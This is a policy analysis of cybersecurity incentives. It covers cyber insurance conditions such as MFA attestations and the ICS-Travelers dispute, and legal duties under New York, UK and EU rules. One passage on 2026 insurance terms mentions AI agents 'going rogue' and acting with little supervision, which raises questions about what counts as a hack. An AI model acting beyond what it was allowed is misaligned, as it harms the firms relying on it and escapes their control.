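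## Insurance conditions: what insurers demand and what changes

Cyber insurance covers some of the costs of an attack, such as investigators, lawyers, lost income and sometimes a ransom. Unlike a platform, an insurer can ask about a customer's whole network, including old programs on the customer's own servers. From about 2021, heavy losses to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, led insurers to require many applicants to have MFA, EDR and off-site backups. By 2025, nearly all the clients of one large broker reported having MFA and EDR. Insurers probably caused some of this adoption, but it is hard to say how much without figures for similar uninsured firms.

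### From the application form to the claim

A manufacturer with 200 employees that wants $1 million of cover would normally go to a broker, who knows from many insurers' forms what they tend to require. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), a study by the British defence think tank RUSI and three universities, found that brokers had begun screening clients more rigorously before approaching insurers. Brokers work on commission, so they earn nothing from a client that no insurer will accept.

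The manufacturer then fills in an application form and a second form about ransomware. Typical questions are whether staff need MFA to log in remotely and whether the firm keeps backups off site. A senior manager signs the answers, which makes them an attestation.

Many insurers also scan the applicant's systems from the internet. One underwriter told MacColl and colleagues that an open remote-desktop port, a common way in for ransomware gangs, meant outright rejection. The insurer offered terms only after checking that the applicant had closed the port. But these scans don't cover the inside of the network, so they won't show whether staff can log in to a file server with just a password.

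If an insurer finds an applicant's security inadequate, it can refuse cover, charge more, or cap what it will pay for ransomware. Refusal gives the applicant the clearest reason to act. In *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, a report for the Geneva Association, which represents insurance companies, Pain and Romanosky (2026) describe how Allianz refused to cover an airport partly because the airport had no MFA for remote access. A discount is a much weaker incentive. Pain and Romanosky point out that saving $10,000 on a premium is unlikely to persuade a firm to spend $100,000 on security.

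Premiums also depend little on security. The report summarises a study by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, who used data from one of the largest US brokers. Firms' security scores, which outside companies calculate mainly from scans, made no meaningful difference to their premiums. Firms' own answers to a questionnaire helped predict whether they got cover. Insurers limited their losses mainly by capping cover, especially for large firms. An insurance condition therefore works more like a certification requirement than a price incentive, though it relies heavily on firms' self-assessment.

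Once the policy starts, insurers usually put less pressure on customers until renewal a year later. They may warn customers about new flaws, as some did in March 2024 about one in Citrix software. A few go further, such as Chubb, which added terms that make customers bear more of the resulting loss if they leave a flaw unpatched for too long. Several other insurers told MacColl and colleagues that they would rather protect their client relationships and market share.

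### What a false answer about MFA can cost

An insurer may discover that an answer on an application was false only when the customer makes a claim. In December 2020, hackers used an administrator's username and password to attack International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. When ICS later applied to the insurer Travelers for cover, it disclosed the attack and said it had since improved its security. It also said it required MFA for remote access, email, and administrators' access to servers and other equipment, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). The company's president signed the MFA attestation in March 2022, and the $1 million policy began on 4 April.

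In May, ransomware hit ICS again. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had used MFA only on its firewall, not on the server the attackers hit. On 6 July, Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy from the start, arguing that it would not have issued the policy if it had known the truth.

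The two sides settled within two months. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that they agreed to treat the policy as void from the beginning, with no cover for any past, present or future claim. ICS therefore lost cover for the attack itself and for any lawsuit a customer might have brought over the same breach. Because of the settlement, the court never ruled on whether the attestation was false or how significant a wrong answer must be before an insurer can cancel a policy.

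The case may have frightened other firms into checking their answers, but the average penalty for a false answer is small. Suppose a firm has a 2% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. Even if the insurer caught every false answer after an attack, lying would cost the firm an average of $20,000 a year in lost cover, which may be less than the cost of adding MFA to its old systems. Insurers also don't reject many claims. The broker Willis Towers Watson analysed 4,650 claims and found that 92% of the potential losses customers reported fell within their cover.

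Some applicants give wrong answers by mistake because "Have you got MFA?" isn't a yes-or-no question, as one broker told MacColl and colleagues. Insurers could catch both lies and mistakes before the policy starts by asking for a copy of the login settings, but this would take them longer and might send the applicant to a competitor.

### Why cheap cover weakens the demands

Insurers call a market "soft" when cover is cheap and plentiful, and "hard" when it is scarce and expensive. In a soft market, an applicant who dislikes one insurer's questions can easily find another that asks fewer. Woods and Moore argued in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* (2020) that this produced a race to the bottom, in which brokers sent clients to the insurers with the least demanding application process. A broker's commission is usually a percentage of the premium, so a broker earns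 more from a broad policy with few security requirements than from a cheaper one with many.

Insurers asked small firms the fewest questions. *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (Nurse, Axon and colleagues, 2020) reports on a 90-minute discussion with 12 insurance professionals, who said that small clients were too numerous to assess in detail and would see close scrutiny as a reason not to buy. An insurer might therefore have little information beyond a short form. One participant from a claims team said that too many questions are onerous for the client, but that asking too few causes the insurer problems later.

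Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters at Lloyd's of London and reviewed earlier studies. In one of those studies, 45% of the pricing formulas that insurers had filed with US regulators did not include information security. Insurers that did give discounts mostly based them on a general impression of good security. The savings were far smaller than the cost of most controls, so they gave customers little financial incentive to adopt them.

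Policies also rarely withdrew cover from customers that neglected security. One insurer did refuse to pay Cottage Health, a hospital group, because of missing patches and factory-default settings, but the common view was that the hospital group's broker should have negotiated the removal of the terms that allowed this.

Card networks avoid this race because they all enforce the same standard, so a shop can't escape PCI DSS by switching networks. Insurers that agreed to refuse anyone without MFA would probably break competition law. A government could solve that problem by setting the minimum, and the Geneva Association's report recommends that insurers and governments work together on common standards that could be used to decide who is eligible for cover.

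### How ransomware hardened the market

Ransomware attacks became more frequent and more damaging from 2019, and insurers lost money on policies they had sold cheaply. They raised prices, and some reduced cover. In a written statement to the US Department of Labor, Marlin (2022) put the average yearly price rise at 133% in December 2021 and about 60% in the second quarter of 2022. Marsh's *More Clients Are Buying Cyber Insurance* (2023) gives a rise of 28% for the last quarter of 2022. If those averages are comparable, a client that paid $20,000 before its December 2021 renewal would have paid about $60,000 after renewing in December 2022.

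Applicants could no longer avoid tough questions by going to another insurer. All ten underwriters and all five brokers whom MacColl and colleagues interviewed said insurers' willingness to offer cover depended much more on an applicant's security than before. Most firms needed MFA and off-site backups to get ransomware cover at all, and insurers commonly asked for EDR and regular patching too. The exceptions were micro businesses and some small firms in low-risk sectors. Most of these interviews took place in late 2021, close to the peak in prices, so they describe insurers at their strictest.

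Price rises slowed to 11% in the first quarter of 2023, and prices later began to fall. The share of firms with these controls doesn't seem to have fallen since, although Woods and Moore's argument about a race to the bottom implies that cheaper cover should have made insurers less demanding again. A firm that has bought EDR and trained its staff to use MFA has little reason to remove them when cover gets cheaper, so a few years of strict requirements may have a lasting effect. A lasting effect is less likely for prompt patching, which a firm has to keep doing. Figures on existing customers can't show whether insurers have relaxed their demands. The best evidence would be how often insurers reject new applicants that lack MFA.

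### What Marsh's clients report

The most detailed figures come from Marsh, a large insurance broker. Its clients answer hundreds of questions about their security in a self-assessment, and Marsh compares the answers with insurance claims. It published results in 2023 and 2025.

| Control | 2023 report | 2025 report | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDR | 82% | 91% | The first figure counted "advanced endpoint security", an older kind of tool |
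| Target time for patching critical flaws | 53% | 89% | The first figure counted only targets of seven days or less |
| Checking email attachments in an isolated system | 75% | 83% | Clients may differ between the two reports |
| MFA | No overall figure | 90% to 100% | No starting point |

The 2025 figures come from Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). The earlier ones come from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, which says that Marsh changes its questions as threats and good practice change, so the 36-point rise in patching targets is doubtful. If the later question counted targets of any length, a firm that had always aimed to patch within 30 days would be a "no" in the earlier figures and a "yes" in the later ones without having changed anything. Having a target also doesn't show how quickly a firm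 patches.

The first report may also describe an earlier period than its date suggests, because it matched clients' answers with claims from November 2020 to November 2021. If so, the rise in EDR from 82% to 91% could have taken about four years instead of two. In either case, Marsh's clients started from a high level. Their answers may also be too favourable, because a good self-assessment can help them get cover.

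Marsh's comparisons with claims have other weaknesses. In the first report, Marsh calculated a "signal strength" for each control by dividing the share of firms without the control that had a claim by the share of firms with it that did. If 6% of firms without a control had a claim and 3% of those with it did, the signal strength would be 2.

| Control | Signal strength |
|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings | 5.58 |
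| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 |
| MFA for remote access | 1.25 |
| MFA for administrators | 0.85 |
| MFA for the most sensitive data and systems | 0.84 |
| All three kinds of MFA | 1.44 |

A value below one means that firms with the control had more claims. MFA for administrators probably scored below one because large firms are more likely both to have it and to make claims, and surely not because it attracts attacks. Marsh didn't adjust for such differences. The score of 5.58 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 96% of firms had the control and the 4% that didn't were probably unusual in other ways.

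The combined figure for MFA implies that firms with all three kinds were about 31% less likely to have a claim (1 - 1/1.44). Microsoft's researchers estimated a much larger reduction, 99%, but only for account takeovers. Claims can also arise from an unpatched server or a breach at a supplier.

Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) looked more closely at how thoroughly firms had deployed each control. Each additional 25% of computers with EDR was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If those reductions multiply, a firm that extended EDR from half its computers to all of them would be about 19% less likely to have a breach. Firms with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with other MFA, but this figure doesn't measure the benefit over having no MFA. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals*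 (2025) reports that results were better still when EDR could block attacks instead of only reporting them.

These are correlations too, and a company that puts EDR on every computer is probably well run in other ways. But the results fit how the controls work, since an intruder needs only one unprotected machine. Insurers should therefore ask what share of computers or accounts a control covers, because they learn little from a yes-or-no question once nearly everyone answers yes.

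### How much of this did insurers cause?

To isolate insurers' effect, we would need to know how many firms had MFA before 2021 and how many similar firms without insurance adopted it afterwards. Okta's *Cyber Insurance Providers Are Now Requiring Multi-Factor Authentication* (2021) reports that 85% of companies worldwide said they had MFA for their employees. If Marsh's clients had started at a similar level, insurers could have raised the share by at most 15 percentage points. However, Okta sells MFA, and a company that used MFA only for email could have answered yes. Insurers may have increased the number of logins MFA covered more than the number of companies using it.

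Figures on MFA at uninsured firms are harder to find. The survey that found two-factor authentication at 47% of UK businesses can't serve as the comparison, because it includes insured firms and most UK businesses are tiny, while Marsh's clients include many large companies.

Surveys of buyers suggest that insurers' demands matter. In one by Sophos, a security company, 76% of firms said they had invested in their defences to apply for insurance. But some would have bought the same products anyway, perhaps a year later.

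Even a survey comparing insured and uninsured firms would be hard to interpret. Ning found that firms with past incidents or poor security scores were more likely to buy cover, so insured firms may start out with worse security than others. Insurers also reject some of the applicants with the worst security, which has the opposite effect on the comparison.

Comparing customers by renewal date would be a better test. Suppose an insurer added an MFA requirement to its forms on 1 March 2021. Customers that had renewed in February could ignore it for almost a year, while those that renewed in April had to comply at once. The two groups should be alike in most other respects, so any difference in how quickly they adopted MFA would probably be due to the requirement. Insurers and large brokers have the data needed for this comparison, namely renewal dates and customers' answers to security questions.

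### The dispute over insurers' influence

In 2020, academics mostly doubted that cyber insurance improved security. Woods and Moore concluded that insurers were good at helping customers after a breach but rarely made them improve their security beforehand. Sullivan and Nurse, in *Cyber Security Incentives and the Role of Cyber Insurance*, found limited evidence that insurance improved security and concluded that the argument for it was largely theoretical.

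Woods has since become more optimistic, arguing in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that ransomware "shattered this equilibrium" and made room for insurers that can measure risk and nudge customers towards better security. Woods now works with Coalition, an insurer that markets itself on these skills, which gives Woods an interest in this view. MacColl and colleagues similarly concluded from their interviews that insurance is one of the few market-based ways to get firms to adopt controls. They also warned that it can't replace regulation, because too few firms buy it and insurers lack reliable data.

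These views can be reconciled. Woods and Moore blamed an oversupply of cover, and many of their interviewees wanted a harder market so that they could ask tougher questions, which insurers did once supply shrank. Woods and Moore's doubts about discounts have also held up, since Ning found that security scores barely affected premiums even in 2021 and 2022.

The legal scholar Shauhin Talesh first described insurers as "compliance managers" that help clients prevent and respond to breaches, but later argued that their services are largely symbolic, making a firm look responsible without making it much safer. Some evidence supports this. The Geneva Association's report cites a survey in which 32.5% of respondents were either unsure whether their policy included free risk-management services or unaware that it did. But Talesh's criticism fits optional services better than conditions of cover,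 because a firm is safer when its insurer makes it close an open port and checks the result.

*Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?* (Adriko and Nurse, 2024) compared 68 insurance application forms from 2016 to 2023 with three standards, including Cyber Essentials. The forms covered a reasonable amount but left out many recommended controls, particularly on governance and on recovering from an attack. These omissions don't necessarily make the forms bad, because a few questions about the controls that stop ransomware may do more good than many about policies and committees. The gaps matter more when insurers overlook an effective control. An earlier study of 24 forms found that they put less emphasis on secure settings, the control that later had the strongest link with claims in Marsh's data.

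### Small firms are mostly out of reach

Insurers can set conditions only for firms that want cover. In 2020, only 4% of UK businesses, and 2% of micro businesses, had a specific cyber policy, according to a government survey cited by Sullivan and Nurse. Another 28% of businesses had some cyber cover within a wider policy, but such policies are less likely to come with security services. These figures predate the hard market and don't count MFA or other conditions, so they show only how few firms insurers could influence through specialist policies at the time.

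In 2026, Pain and Romanosky still described uptake among small and medium-sized firms as low. In surveys they cite, 36% of such firms in the UK said cost put them off, and only 35% of small organisations were confident that their insurance would cover their losses. Their report therefore recommends simpler policies, clearer language, and selling cover through technology providers that small firms already use. The Geneva Association, as an industry body, benefits if more firms buy insurance, but its report openly acknowledges that insurers have limited knowledge of their customers' security.

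Stricter conditions can leave small firms worse off. If an insurer demands MFA and a small firm can't afford to replace old software that doesn't support it, the firm may go uninsured. It then has neither MFA nor the money and expert help it would need after an attack. Insurers' exemptions for some micro businesses avoid this but leave those firms under little pressure to improve. The free cover that comes with Cyber Essentials instead rewards small firms that have already adopted basic controls.

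Some companies buy cyber insurance only because a customer's contract requires it. This can extend insurers' influence to suppliers that would otherwise go uninsured, since a supplier may have to adopt MFA to get a policy and keep the customer. But these suppliers also have a strong incentive to look for the insurer with the least demanding application form.

### AI-enabled attacks and the terms of 2026

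Insurers can change their demands faster than most rule-makers can. If customers' renewals are spread evenly over the year, a new question on the form will reach half of them in six months and all of them in 12. By contrast, PCI DSS gave firms three years to meet many of its latest requirements. But insurers still have to notice that attackers have changed their methods. In *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask*, San Jose (2026) warned in November that a shift in how ransomware gets into systems was putting clients' expected cover at risk.

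Much of the debate in 2026 has been about what policies should pay for. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) describes how AI agents, which can act with little supervision, have raised new questions about what counts as a hack. *You can’t really separate them* (Snape, 2026) presents the insurer HSB's case for keeping AI-powered attacks within ordinary cyber cover. HSB's position seems sensible, because a victim often can't tell whether the attacker used AI, and an exclusion would invite disputes over nearly every claim.

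Insurance coverage for losses caused by a company's own AI systems is less settled. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that researchers at the think tank RAND found some insurers excluding such losses, while most had stated no position. This silence does little to encourage precautions, because a firm that is unsure whether it is covered doesn't know what it must do to stay covered.

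AI may push premiums back up. Coalition warned in November 2026 that AI-enabled attacks could increase claims and premiums as email scams and financial fraud become more frequent (Underhill, 2026). Another hard market would give insurers more power to set conditions, as the one in 2021 did, but only after they had suffered losses. It could also leave more small firms without cover just as attacks increase.

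Help after a breach, which Woods and Moore called the success story of cyber insurance, is under strain too. Satter (2026), in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, reports that the Israeli security company Sygnia reached its limit in late October. Insurers usually give customers a list of approved response firms, but the list helps little if every firm on it is busy. Insurers could reserve capacity in advance, but customers may not want to pay for this while cover is cheap.

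The controls insurers demanded after 2020 also don't address every AI-enabled attack. Woods (2026), in *Viewpoint*, describes an employee joining a video call with what appears to be the parent company's chief executive. If the employee then sends money to a criminal, MFA and EDR may not help, because a real employee has made the payment from a company computer. A rule that staff must confirm unusual payments by calling a number they already have would be more useful. An insurer can't check for such a rule by scanning the firm from the internet, so it would have to rely on another signed answer or ask to see the payment records.

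## Legal duties on firms and product makers

Laws can reach firms that don't sell to the government, take card payments or buy insurance. They can also bind the maker of a product, so that buyers are protected without having to do anything. Lawmakers can require a particular control, set security rules for products, make firms pay for harm, or make them disclose breaches. Recent laws in New York, the UK and the EU took effect three to five years after they were proposed. US states passed their breach disclosure laws much faster, but the measured benefits are small.

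| Law | Who must do what | Main sanction | From proposal to effect | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York MFA rule | Financial firms must use MFA for everyone who logs in | Civil penalties | 3 years (November 2022 to November 2025) | None published |
| UK product security law | Makers of smart devices must avoid default passwords and publish two kinds of information | Up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | 5 years (May 2019 to April 2024) | More makers publish a way to report flaws |
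| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products must build them securely and fix and report flaws | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | 5¼ years (September 2022 to December 2027), with reporting after 4 | Too early |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers must compensate people harmed by defective products, including software | Damages | 4¼ years (September 2022 to December 2026) | Too early |
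| US state breach laws | Firms must tell people whose data they have lost | State penalties and, in some states, lawsuits | 10 months on average | About 6% fewer reports of identity theft |

### New York's MFA rule

New York's Department of Financial Services regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms in the state. Its earlier cybersecurity rule required multi-factor authentication (MFA) only for people reaching a firm's internal network from outside, according to Steptoe's *Final NYDFS Cybersecurity Rules Take Effect*. Since 1 November 2025, the rule has required it for "any individual accessing any information systems of a covered entity" (quoted in Orrick's *NYDFS’ amendments go into effect on November 1*, 2025), so staff working on site now need a second proof of identity too. Smaller firms have a limited exemption, and a firm's security chief can approve an equivalent control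 in writing.

The department adopted the change in 2023 but gave firms two more years because of the cost and burden, as Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Final Cybersecurity Rules* (2025) explains. However, it published detailed answers on how to set up compliant MFA only after the deadline had passed, according to Ropes & Gray's *NYDFS-Regulated Entities Face Stronger Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026).

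Every April, a firm's top executive and its security chief must certify that the firm complied during the previous calendar year, or admit in writing that it didn't. The certification due on 15 April 2026 therefore covered only two months of the wider MFA rule, and the first to cover a full year is due in April 2027. Firms certify their own compliance, but a named executive who signs has a personal reason to check it. The department can also impose penalties, and Steptoe mentions one of $2 million in 2025 for alleged violations.

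The department doesn't appear to have published how many firms have MFA on every login. The exemption for smaller firms would make the rule's effect easier to measure, because firms just above the size limits are probably much like firms just below them. If MFA spread faster among the slightly larger firms after 2023, the rule would be the likely cause.

### The UK ban on default passwords

Many smart devices used to come with the same password on every unit, such as "admin", so anyone who looked it up could take over thousands of cameras or routers. In 2018, the UK first tried a voluntary code of 13 guidelines. In May 2019, it consulted on making the top three compulsory, and the law took effect on 29 April 2024, according to the government's guidance page, *Regulations*.

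Makers may no longer use default passwords that are universal or easy to guess. They must publish a way to report security flaws and say how long a device will get security updates. Importers and retailers have duties too. The law leaves out some products, including medical devices, smart meters and most laptops. Makers declare their own compliance, and the law doesn't require outside testing.

Researchers for the UK government surveyed makers shortly before the deadline. DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024) reports that 52% said all their products met the password rule, 58% had a contact for reporting flaws, and 27% stated their update periods. Only 33 of the 394 firms identified took part, and some declined because they feared revealing that they didn't comply. The researchers also checked the public information of 70 firms and found evidence of a compliant contact at only about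 a third.

### What happened after the UK deadline

The best later measurement comes from Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*. They checked the websites of 491 makers of popular devices around the world for a public policy on reporting flaws, so the measure doesn't depend on what makers say about themselves. They found a policy at 40.5% of makers, up from 35.6% in 2024 and 24.0% in 2023.

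The share rose by nearly 12 points in the year the law took effect, partly because the researchers had added many makers to the sample in 2023, which lowered that year's figure. The average rise was 4.4 points a year between 2018 and 2022 and 4.5 points a year between 2022 and 2025. The worldwide figures therefore show almost no acceleration, though many of these makers may not sell in the UK.

The UK law appears more effective when judged by a narrower measure, the share of makers that say when they will respond to a report, as the law requires. Panesar and colleagues found that this share more than doubled in 2024, to about 21%, and reached 27.7% in 2025. Some of the new policies mention the UK law by name.

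They also checked the makers of the most popular devices at large retailers:

| Retailers | Makers with a policy, 2024 | Makers with a policy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 73% | 86% |
| Elsewhere in Europe | 61% | 77% |
| US | 45% | 78% |

UK retailers did best in both years, which is consistent with the law having an effect. But retailers elsewhere have been catching up, probably in part because the same brands sell everywhere. The researchers changed how many makers they checked per shop, so the year-to-year comparisons are rough. At Amazon UK, six of the 15 makers still had no policy more than a year after the law made a reporting contact compulsory.

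These figures don't cover passwords. *Am I Just Dumb?* (2026) cites a survey of manuals for 170 devices, 4.7% of which described a default password. Its own tests of six devices found no shared default. Such passwords now seem rare, but the UK ban isn't the only reason. California had banned them from 2020 (Schneier, 2024, *The UK Bans Default Passwords*), and some makers had probably stopped using them before that.

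Enforcement has been gentle so far. The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, assessed over 100 products and checked more than 200 makers' policies in the year to March 2026, according to its *Delivery Report 2025/26*. It described this work as establishing a baseline and supporting corrections. Its published list of enforcement actions from October 2025 to March 2026 has headings for construction products and product safety, but none for product security.

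### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's law covers far more than the UK's, including most software and hardware that can connect to a network. Makers must ship products with secure settings, fix flaws free of charge and, where applicable, deliver the fixes automatically. They should generally support a product for at least five years, though *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the vague wording seems to allow a shorter period in some cases.

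The Act entered into force in December 2024, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The duty to report flaws started earlier, on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *CRA reporting*). *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a change from mostly voluntary sharing to a legal obligation.

If the maker of a home router, for example, learns that criminals are using a flaw in it, the maker must send an early warning through a single EU website within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix is available. The notifications go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Like the US KEV catalog, this system covers flaws that are already being exploited, but it requires the maker to report them. Reporting could give defenders earlier warning, but it doesn't itself fix the flaw.

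Makers have to report flaws in products they have already sold, but the design rules generally apply only to products first put on the market from December 2027. If people keep each device for eight years and replace devices at a steady rate, the design rules will cover only half of those in use by December 2031, nine years after the Commission proposed the law.

The UK law affected products in shops sooner because it applied to any device on sale after the deadline, including old stock. Makers complained to DSIT's researchers that they might have to scrap devices they couldn't change. A regulator that wants quick adoption has to weigh that waste against letting insecure products be sold for more years.

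### Paying for harm: the EU's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software as a product. A person harmed by a defective product has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Weak security can be a defect, and so can a maker's failure to supply a security update.

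If a hacker uses a flaw in a smart heating system to burst someone's pipes, the owner could claim compensation from the maker for the damage to the house. The maker couldn't reduce its liability just because the hacker was also to blame. Owners could also claim for family photos that a hacker wiped.

The Directive leaves out most of the losses that worry security officials. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose factory is shut down by ransomware gets nothing. The Directive also does not cover leaked data, so people must claim for that under privacy law. A business can still sue a software supplier under its contract, but those contracts usually limit what the supplier has to pay.

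### Should software makers pay?

The economic case for liability is that whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should bear it. Suppose a flaw affects a million routers. The maker could fix it for $500,000, or 50 cents a router, while each owner might need an hour and some technical knowledge to work around it. But the maker has little reason to do so if the owners bear the losses. In the United States, software licences usually disclaim responsibility for such losses, and courts often reject negligence claims when the harm is purely financial.

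The first difficulty is proving what caused the harm. An intruder might combine a flaw in one company's software with a stolen password and a server that the victim forgot to patch, and the victim may not have kept the logs that would show which of these mattered. If the maker had released a fix a month before the attack, the victim arguably bears much of the blame. EU law lets courts order makers to hand over evidence, and it presumes a defect if a maker refuses or has broken mandatory safety rules. Breaking the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore make a later claim for damages easier to win.

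Much open-source software comes from volunteers who earn nothing from it and could not pay damages. The EU exempts free software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. A company that builds the same code into a paid product is liable for the result, which gives it a reason to check the code or pay someone to maintain it. The Cyber Resilience Act puts lighter duties on "stewards", such as foundations that support widely used projects. They will have to report exploited flaws to the extent that they are involved in development, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026).

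Courts are also slow. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers and grounded many Delta flights. Delta sued that October, and a judge in Georgia took until May 2025 to decide that most of its claims could go ahead. A dispute over a hacked network would be harder to resolve, because the Delta case involved a single supplier and an undisputed cause.

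Firms that expect to lose a lawsuit may improve their products before any court has ruled. This is more likely when the mistake is easy to define and prove, such as shipping a shared password or refusing to fix a known flaw. A general duty to write "secure" software is much harder to act on, and judges may take years to settle what it means. For that kind of duty, a regulator's list of requirements will probably work sooner.

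### Making firms disclose breaches

Lawmakers hope that breach notification laws like California's will help customers protect themselves after a breach and encourage firms to invest in security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of notifying them. By the end of 2009, 45 US states had such a law.

The best-known test, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), used the spread of these laws as a natural experiment. It grouped monthly counts of identity theft reported to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, into half-years from 2002 to 2009, giving 16 periods for each of 50 states, or 800 observations. It then used difference-in-differences, adjusting for income, unemployment, population, other fraud and related laws, such as those that let people freeze their credit records.

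An early version of a study by Romanosky and colleagues found that data breach disclosure laws cut reports of identity theft by 5.7%, with a plausible range of 1.7% to 9.8%. The estimate in the published version was 6.1%. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones, and the effect was clearest about a year after adoption.

The researchers found no sign that states with more identity theft had passed their laws sooner, which could have distorted the result. They also checked whether the laws had made people more likely to report thefts, using newspaper coverage of identity theft as a rough guide, and their result held up.

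But the size of the effect is a little surprising. The data covered identity theft of every kind, including theft from stolen wallets and post, which a breach law shouldn't affect. If breaches caused 30% of thefts, the upper figure cited in the study's early version, a 5.7% fall in all reports would mean a 19% fall in those caused by breaches. That is a large fall, given that 44% of victims in one survey the study cites ignored the letter telling them about the breach. Economists have since found that this kind of analysis can mislead when places adopt a law at different times, because it partly compares late adopters with earlier ones whose results may still be changing.

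Other studies have looked at whether disclosure hurts firms enough to change their behaviour. Home Depot, a US chain of hardware stores, lost the details of 56 million payment cards in 2014. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a rival Lowe's within three miles with 114 that didn't. If customers had wanted to punish Home Depot, the stores near a Lowe's should have lost more business, but the study found no such difference in the ten weeks or so after the news.

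The estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a drop of 15%. The estimate for customer visits is more precise and makes a relative fall of more than about 5% unlikely. One chain's experience is not conclusive, and a breached firm also pays for notification letters, lawyers and investigations. Still, these results suggest that fear of losing customers is a weak reason to invest in security.

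The evidence suggests that firms responded modestly. In the Murciano-Goroff study described earlier, California's law made firms' server software only ten to fifteen days newer. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that firms were more likely to increase their investment in security after the laws passed. The number of breaches is a less reliable measure, because the laws also reveal breaches that firms would once have kept quiet, and studies of breach counts disagree.

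Breach laws can take effect quickly. The average state took 10.2 months to go from filing a bill to having a law in force, although the slowest took two and a half years. States could copy California's text, and firms didn't need to install anything before the law could take effect.

### When a false promise becomes a debt

The US False Claims Act dates from the Civil War, when suppliers cheated the Union army. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. If a contract requires certain security controls and the supplier knows it lacks them, its invoices can count as false claims, provided the missing controls matter to the government's decision to pay.

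A supplier that loses such a case owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. Suppose it sent 20 invoices, and a court finds that the government overpaid by $500,000. The supplier would owe $1.5 million in damages and at least $280,000 in penalties, even if no breach had occurred.

In March 2025, the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had told the Pentagon in January 2021 that it scored 104 under NIST 800-171, on a scale from -203 to 110. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired calculated the score as -142. The company didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

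The case began with a whistleblower, who received $851,000 of the settlement. The Act lets insiders sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, usually 15% to 30%. This partly solves the problem of checking self-assessments, because an employee who runs the systems can see what a questionnaire or an outside scan would miss. Whistleblowers matter more now that the Pentagon has suspended CMMC's outside assessments.

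However, the Act punishes false statements, not poor security. A contractor that honestly reports a low score may lose work but owes nothing under the Act. Some firms will respond by fixing their systems and others by wording their answers more carefully, and settlements can't show how many firms do each. A study could compare contractors' scores before and after a well-publicised case, but a fall in scores might just mean that firms had become more honest.

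### Safe harbours

A safe harbour reduces a firm's liability if it follows a named standard. Since 2018, Ohio firms sued over a data breach have had a defence against negligence and similar claims if their written security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A Texas safe harbour has protected firms with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages since September 2025. To qualify, the smallest firms need only basic measures such as password rules and staff training.

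The best evidence that safe harbours raise adoption comes from a narrower kind, found in many breach laws, that excuses a firm from notifying customers if the lost data was encrypted. Murciano-Goroff cites a 2011 study by Miller and Tucker which found that firms invested more in encryption in states with this exemption. The study also found that encryption software didn't reduce publicised data losses overall, perhaps because insiders could still get at the data.

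Nobody appears to have measured whether the broader laws in Ohio and Texas have had a similar effect. Their effect may well be smaller, because a firm can tell whether a laptop is encrypted but can't be sure that a court will find, years later, after a breach, that its whole programme "reasonably conformed" to a framework. The protection is also worth little to a firm that doesn't expect anyone to sue. Researchers could test Ohio's law by comparing the age of server software there and in neighbouring states before and after 2018, as Murciano-Goroff did for California.

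### US policy in late 2026

The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for a law making software companies liable for insecure products, with a safe harbour for those that followed good practice. Congress has not passed such a law. States still set the breach notification rules for most firms.

Federal policy has since moved away from compulsory checks. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew its memos on software suppliers' attestations. This spared suppliers some paperwork, but it also removed a signed statement that the government could have used under the False Claims Act against a supplier that lied. The remaining duties come from state laws, rules for particular industries and individual contracts.

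Foreign laws may fill part of the gap. Schneier argued that bans on default passwords benefit people everywhere, and makers have good reason to avoid building a separate, less secure version of a device for markets without such bans. An American company that sells routers in Europe will have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027, whatever Congress does. Its American customers will probably get the same secure settings, though the company could give them a shorter period of free updates.

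## Telling real security from paper compliance

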